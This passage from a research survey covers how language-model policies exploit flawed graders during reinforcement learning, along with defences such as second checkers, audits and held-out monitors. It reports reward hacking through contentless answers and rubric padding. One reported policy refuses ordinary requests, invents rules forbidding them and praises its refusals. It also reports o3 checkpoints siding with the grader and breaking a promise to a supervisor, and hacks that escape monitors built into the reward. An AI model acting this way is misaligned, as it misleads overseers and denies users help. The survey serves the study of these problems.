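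The effect of retraining a grader depends heavily on the training examples. For another grader, Omni-Judge, Li and colleagues measured the share of problems on which at least one unseen string worked. The share was 30.4% before retraining, 4.0% after retraining on ten strings of varied kinds, and 98.2% after retraining on the ten most effective strings instead. Each figure comes from one fine-tuning run, but the last shows that retraining on a narrow set of failures can make a grader worse.

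Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The 7-billion-parameter grader trained on this mix accepted contentless answers 0.1% of the time, and its agreement with human graders did not fall. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, which on their own cut the rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The group did not train a policy against the new grader.

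Changes that need no retraining were less successful. Asking Qwen2.5-72B to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered its average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the same change raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question, so that the grader could only compare the output with the reference, worked better on mathematics, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's rate on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%. The rate was still 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where a grader often needs the question to judge the answer.

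### Credit for criteria that the answer does not meet

Training against a rubric grader can go wrong without any visible collapse. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They used GPT-4o-mini as the weak training grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers, but their scores were not used as rewards.

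Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so the shares below are conservative.

| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel on the untrained policy's answers | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
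| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Training with the weak grader also stopped improving the policy on HealthBench, a separate test that uses medical conversations and rubrics written by physicians. The policy's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong grader, the score rose to about 0.32 and stayed there. The share of wrong credits under the weak medical grader rose by about as much for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

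The policy did not settle on one trick, as the policies with empty outputs had. The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of mistake, which were almost equally common:

- **Partial answers.** The criterion asked for several things, and the answer supplied only some of them.
- **Unstated claims.** The grader inferred something that the answer never said.
- **Loose matches.** The answer covered the right topic but did not make the required point.

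The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have learned to write answers that touch on everything a rubric might include, which exposes every kind of leniency in the grader at once.

### A rubric that rewards the wrong things

A grader can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. To separate this *rubric error* from grader error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical policy's answers from before and after training with the strong grader, first with the rubric and then without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

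On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or on leaving something out. The medical answers became 2.8 times as long during training.

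The instructions for the comparison without a rubric may have exaggerated the result. The panel had to score conciseness as one of five criteria and rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. All the evaluators were models, and each training set-up was run only once. Even so, the lower score for factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

Replacing the weak grader with the strong one more than halved the loss of overall quality in both subjects but did not remove it. A better grader can't fix a rubric that doesn't cover errors and padding. Better rubrics might help, and Gupta and Joshi cite some evidence that they do. Policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writers had reference answers and 32.0 when they did not.

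### Biases added on purpose

Real graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added one known bias at a time. Their grader scored each answer against a rubric, then a second prompt added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had a chosen feature. They tried four features on two tasks, with Qwen3-4B as the policy.

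The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never did so in the other two, perhaps because it rarely wrote the feature on those tasks and would have needed longer to find the bias.

To explain the timing, the researchers calculated an *odds ratio* from the first 60 steps, which compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers. If 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones have it, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers.

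| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | A set format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical advice | Good wishes | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical advice | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
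| Medical advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

Without any added bias, training produced scores of 33.3 for instructions and 47.4 for medical advice. Features that correlated with good answers spread early, as did the trigger words that correlated with right answers in the arithmetic experiments. Self-praise spread last and did the most damage on both tasks. Seeing no problems in the first few hundred steps is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe, since the most harmful bias may take the longest to appear.

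### Graders that reason before they score

A grader that works through an answer before scoring it should be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using graders that give each answer a single score from 0 to 9. The standard was a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which labelled the smaller graders' training data and later evaluated the policies.

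Graders that scored answers directly failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Policies trained against them earned nearly the maximum reward, but the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger graders only delayed this. Neither a penalty for moving too far from the original policy nor giving the graders rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b prevented it.

The reasoning graders seemed to work. They had 4 or 8 billion parameters and had learned to imitate both gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and its scores. Policies trained against them also received high scores from gpt-oss-120b, and these scores rose steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

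The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, which started from Llama-3.1-8B. In every one, the policy did what it had learned to do in training: it refused an ordinary request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added a passage praising the refusal. Even after the researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn about this trick, it still gave high scores.

The trick also worked on a grader that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3, which scored 92.4%.

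This result depended on the graders imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. When the group trained reasoning graders without that reasoning to copy, policies fooled those graders but not gpt-oss-120b. The imitators had probably inherited gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool them also learned to fool it. Because gpt-oss-120b was the grader used for evaluation, the resulting high scores looked like success.

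### Graders of steps and actions

Graders called *process reward models* score each step of a solution instead of the whole output. They could in principle catch a right answer that rests on bad reasoning, which answer matching misses. But they learn from labelled steps, and Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used collection, are wrong.

Policies can exploit these graders too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 43% of a policy's gain in reward disappeared when its solutions were reworded, so the grader had been rewarding style as well as logic. When Agrawal and colleagues used a step grader as the only source of reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. They avoided this by using the step grader only when every output in a group had the wrong final answer. GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from such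 a group, and the rule prevents a persuasive wrong solution from outranking a correct one.

Limiting the model's role also helps with agents, whose actions are harder to grade than a single answer. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) scores agents that use simulated phone apps to do things like send messages or update a calendar. People specified the changes each task requires. A program checks exact details such as identifiers, as well as the order and timing of the agent's changes. A language model judges only flexible parts such as the wording of a message. The grader also includes checks against hacking.

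Of the attempts this grader accepted in a set of 450 human-labelled attempts, 99% were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model judging alone. Both figures come from recorded attempts, not from a policy in training.

### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

A grader's accuracy on a fixed test matters up to a point. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which graders with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than when it started, while graders at 92% or more improved it. But among reasonably accurate graders, accuracy poorly predicts how easily a policy can exploit them. The table compares Zhao and colleagues' results on VerifyBench, a test of reference-based grading, with how often the same graders accepted answers with no content.

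| Grader | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Contentless answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% |

A test set for a grader usually contains answers from models that were trying to solve the problems. If none of those answers is empty, accepting every empty answer doesn't lower the grader's score. Training against that grader then moves the policy towards the kinds of answers the test set left out.

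In both the rubric and reasoning experiments, graders with similar agreement scores produced different results in training. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong graders differed by only four to six points on a 100-point measure of agreement with human experts, yet one wrongly gave credit seven times as often as the other during training. In Liu and colleagues' study, two reasoning graders scored 85.94 and 85.99 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect agreement, but only the policies trained against one of them went on to fool gpt-oss-120b.

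A grader's resistance to deliberate attacks does not always predict how well it holds up in training. When Li and colleagues tried their attack strings on MATH problems, at least one string fooled Omni-Judge on 99.4% of them, while none fooled another grader, general-verifier. In training, however, the small policy never learned to exploit Omni-Judge's weakness, and the run did not collapse. All five runs with general-verifier collapsed because it invented final answers for solutions that had been cut short and then approved them, a failure the attack strings had not tested for.

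Measuring a grader on the policy's own outputs during training is safer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this by scoring the policy every 20 steps with both the training grader and a stronger one from another model family. A constant bias in either grader would not widen the gap between their scores over time, so a widening gap is a sign of hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second grader. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is hidden. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But it doesn't detect a bad rubric. With the strong medical grader, the difference kept shrinking while the answers became less accurate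 and more padded.

A second grader can also miss problems. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning graders, the policy's scores rose with both the training grader and gpt-oss-120b, so looking for a widening gap between the two graders' scores would not have exposed the invented rules. The researchers found them by reading the outputs.

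## What a second checker adds

A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Littlewood and Miller's formula for separately written programs shows how much the benefit can vary. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of the policy's errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of errors. But suppose a fifth of the errors are hard to spot, and each checker misses half of those and none of the rest. Each checker still misses 10% overall, but the share that both miss is

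$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.05 = (0.1 \times 0.1) + 0.04$$

The 0.04 is the covariance, and it makes the pair five times worse than independent checkers. Checkers with different weaknesses can do better than independent ones. If one misses only algebra errors and the other misses only geometry errors, no error gets past both.

A developer also has to decide what happens when the checkers disagree. The table assumes that each checker rejects 10% of correct outputs, independently of the other, and that 30% of the policy's outputs are correct.

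| Rule | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | $J$ | Rewarded outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 21% |
| Both must accept, independent misses | 1% | 19% | 0.80 | 3% |
| Both must accept, both miss the hard errors | 5% | 19% | 0.76 | 13% |
| Either may accept, independent misses | 19% | 1% | 0.80 | 31% |

Requiring both checkers to accept nearly doubles the false rejections. If their misses are independent, $J$ doesn't change, because the drop in false acceptances only offsets the rise in false rejections. The second checker can still be worthwhile, since false acceptances are the errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

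When both checkers must accept an output, the policy can exploit them only by finding one that gets past both. Accepting an output that passes either checker lets the policy exploit the weaker one, so each new checker also adds its own flaws. Requiring both to accept still has limits. Two Lean kernels with different bugs accepted the same false disproof, and nine model graders were worth about as much as two independent ones.

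### Reviewing only the rejections

When rule-based answer checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers, so developers often let a model overturn their rejections. TinyV uses a model with 1.5 billion parameters to review only the answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report that this improved trained policies by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The hybrid checker that Huang and colleagues tested on mathematics works the same way. It improved results by 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

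Both systems accept an output if either checker does, so a policy that learns to fool the model-based checker gets the full reward. Huang and colleagues' policy did this when it began submitting single brackets. TinyV's developers did not report how often their model accepts wrong answers, so its gains are weak evidence of how reliable it would be with a stronger policy or a longer run.

A small model can also estimate the rules' error rate without deciding any rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues that sends about 10% of the rules' rejections to a small model and uses its verdicts to estimate the false rejection rate. The training algorithm then corrects its updates for that rate. When the rules rejected certain answer formats, the run scored 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. The same forward correction failed in Zhu and Kang's experiment, where the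 wrong labels matched the policy's own mistakes.

### A few checks from outside

One checker's training record can't show which accepted outputs are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on that record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct outputs. If the checker accepts two kinds of answer and only one is right, the record looks the same whichever one it is. A correction that suppresses the error in one case would therefore suppress the right answer in the other.

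A second checker can catch errors that the first one rewards by checking some of the accepted outputs for correctness. Moya and colleagues trained a language model whose reward rose while its correctness fell, then reversed the trend with a correction based on such audits. Their guarantee holds only if the correction outweighs the push from the faulty reward.

Outside checks are especially useful when a policy trains on its own majority votes, because nothing independent verifies those votes. Gupta and Joshi describe three ways to add such a check.

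JURY-RL selects the most common answer among the policy's outputs, which a Lean proof must then confirm. Across nine benchmarks, three models trained this way matched the results of training on true answers. One model averaged 35.40 with the Lean check and 35.56 with true answers. The check is imperfect because software must first translate the answer into a formal statement, and the pipeline's precision was 84.5%. But a popular wrong answer passes only if the translation or the proof check also fails, which an arithmetic error by the policy usually won't cause.

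*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used true answers for 20% of the training problems. This prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when they labelled a random 20%. Suppose the majority answer is wrong on 30% of problems. Labelling a random 20% of all problems leaves 24% with wrong labels, while labelling only problems where the majority is wrong leaves 10%. Real selection will fall between the two, because nobody knows in advance which majority answers are wrong.

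*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* used a tool-based checker, and only 25% to 39% of the outputs it approved were correct. Giving approved outputs more weight in the vote still beat ordinary majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the outputs the checker did not approve made results worse.

The same checker can help as a weight and hurt as a filter, as a small example shows. A policy writes 16 outputs for each of two problems. The checker approves eight of the 32 outputs, but only two of those eight are right. The table lists the votes for the right answer and for the most common wrong answer. The remaining votes are scattered among other wrong answers.

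| Voting rule | Problem 1, right to wrong | Problem 2, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every output counts once | 7 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
| Only approved outputs count | 0 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Approved outputs count three times | 7 to 6 | 8 to 7 |

The filter corrects the answer to the second problem but gets the first wrong, because the checker approved none of the right answers there. The weights give the right answer to both, because a weak checker can change the result of a close vote but can't easily change a clear one.

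### Alternating with an exact checker

A developer may have a trustworthy checker that is too expensive to use on every step. Egashira and colleagues tested this situation on their arithmetic task by alternating between a flawed checker and an exact one.

When the flaw alone caused a plateau, using the exact checker every tenth step kept the policy improving, though more slowly than using it at every step. When the flaw caused a collapse, using the exact checker every tenth step only slowed the collapse a little, and preventing it required using the exact checker every second step.

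In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger even when its arithmetic improved. It learned to write the trigger and solve the sum in the same output. The flawed checker then accepted every output, so every advantage on its steps was zero and the policy learned only from the exact checker's steps. A 500-step run with an exact check every ten steps therefore has about 50 useful steps once the trigger has spread.

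Plateaus are easier to fix than collapses. A model can use a trigger such as "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic correctly, so the exact checker still has right answers to reward. But a model that invents Python results does so instead of doing the arithmetic. After nine steps of rewards for that habit, it may produce few correct outputs for the exact checker to reinforce.

The flawed checker also can no longer measure progress, because the trigger survives. It would give a perfect score to any policy that writes the trigger, whether the policy solves every sum or none.

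### A policy that learns what its grader wants

If a developer combines enough checkers to reward only good behaviour in training, the policy may learn either to do the task or to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Both policies earn the same reward as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so adding another checker can't distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested whether a model favors its grader over its users by changing what the model believes each prefers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If both copies adopt the style they think the grader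 prefers, the model is putting its grader first. The researchers also made versions in which the grader disagreed with OpenAI's leadership or with an invented EU law.

They applied this to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

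The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool it needs to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look safer.

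The method also gave sensible results on models with a known history. Training that taught gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 points. But the rise across the o3 run was clear on only two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning on checked rewards (RLVR), and did not find the effect. RLVR therefore doesn't always produce this tendency, and the o3 result comes from a single run that outsiders can't examine.

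### Would more varied training help?

Training on many different tasks and checkers can defend against exploits, because a trick that works on one checker may fail on the next. But more varied training may also favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward itself. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) predicts this effect for a fixed amount of compute, using a mathematical framework it introduces for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

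The reasoning is similar to that behind the earlier finding that policies exploit general shortcuts more readily than isolated gaps. Suppose a run has 10,000 updates. With one environment, all 10,000 can reinforce a trick specific to it. If the updates are split evenly across 100 environments, only 100 can reinforce each specific trick, but all 10,000 can still reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards.

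A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GRPO to train a simple policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions. Some actions carried a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when it tended to occur in good actions and rarer when it tended to occur in bad ones. The researchers describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. In its simplest form, it is

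$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

where $z$ is the trait, $w$ is reproductive success and a bar marks an average. In training, how strongly an update reinforces an output plays the part of reproductive success.

Van der Weij and colleagues checked their framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines, but the effect of varied training on reward-seeking in large models remains a prediction. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion from a toy model and presents it as a hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided that training is varied enough. The o3 experiment doesn't test this idea because it followed one run and didn't compare more and less varied training. Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, but their data cover only part of one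 company's past run.

### Keeping one checker out of training

Developers often keep a more trustworthy checker out of training and use it only to measure whether a policy is improving or exploiting its training checker. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting this *held-out* score beside the training reward, and measuring the training checker's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. If the training reward rises while the held-out score stays flat, the policy is probably exploiting an error in the training checker.

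The held-out score is informative because nothing has pushed the policy towards that checker's mistakes. The score loses this advantage if a developer adds the checker to the reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor can work well at first but fail to detect hacking later if its verdicts affect the reward. Training then favours the hacks the monitor can't detect.

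Using the held-out checker to choose between models also weakens it, though more slowly. Suppose 20 checkpoints all solve 60% of problems, and each held-out score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 63.7% on average, even though that checkpoint is no better than the others. If some checkpoints produce outputs that fool the checker, selection will favour those too. The same applies when developers use the held-out score to decide when to stop training, set the learning rate or filter data. The developers then need a fresh checker, or new human labels, to measure the result.

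A held-out checker can be compromised even if it plays no part in training. This happened to gpt-oss-120b when the training graders had learned to imitate its reasoning. A held-out checker needs different weaknesses from the training checker as well as a separate role.

Hu, Ward and colleagues propose a way to use a monitor in training without rewarding the policy for evading it. When the monitor detects a hack, their method, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from it to a designated set of parameters rather than penalising the hack. The developer removes these parameters after training. In their experiments, this removal could also prevent hacks the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors.
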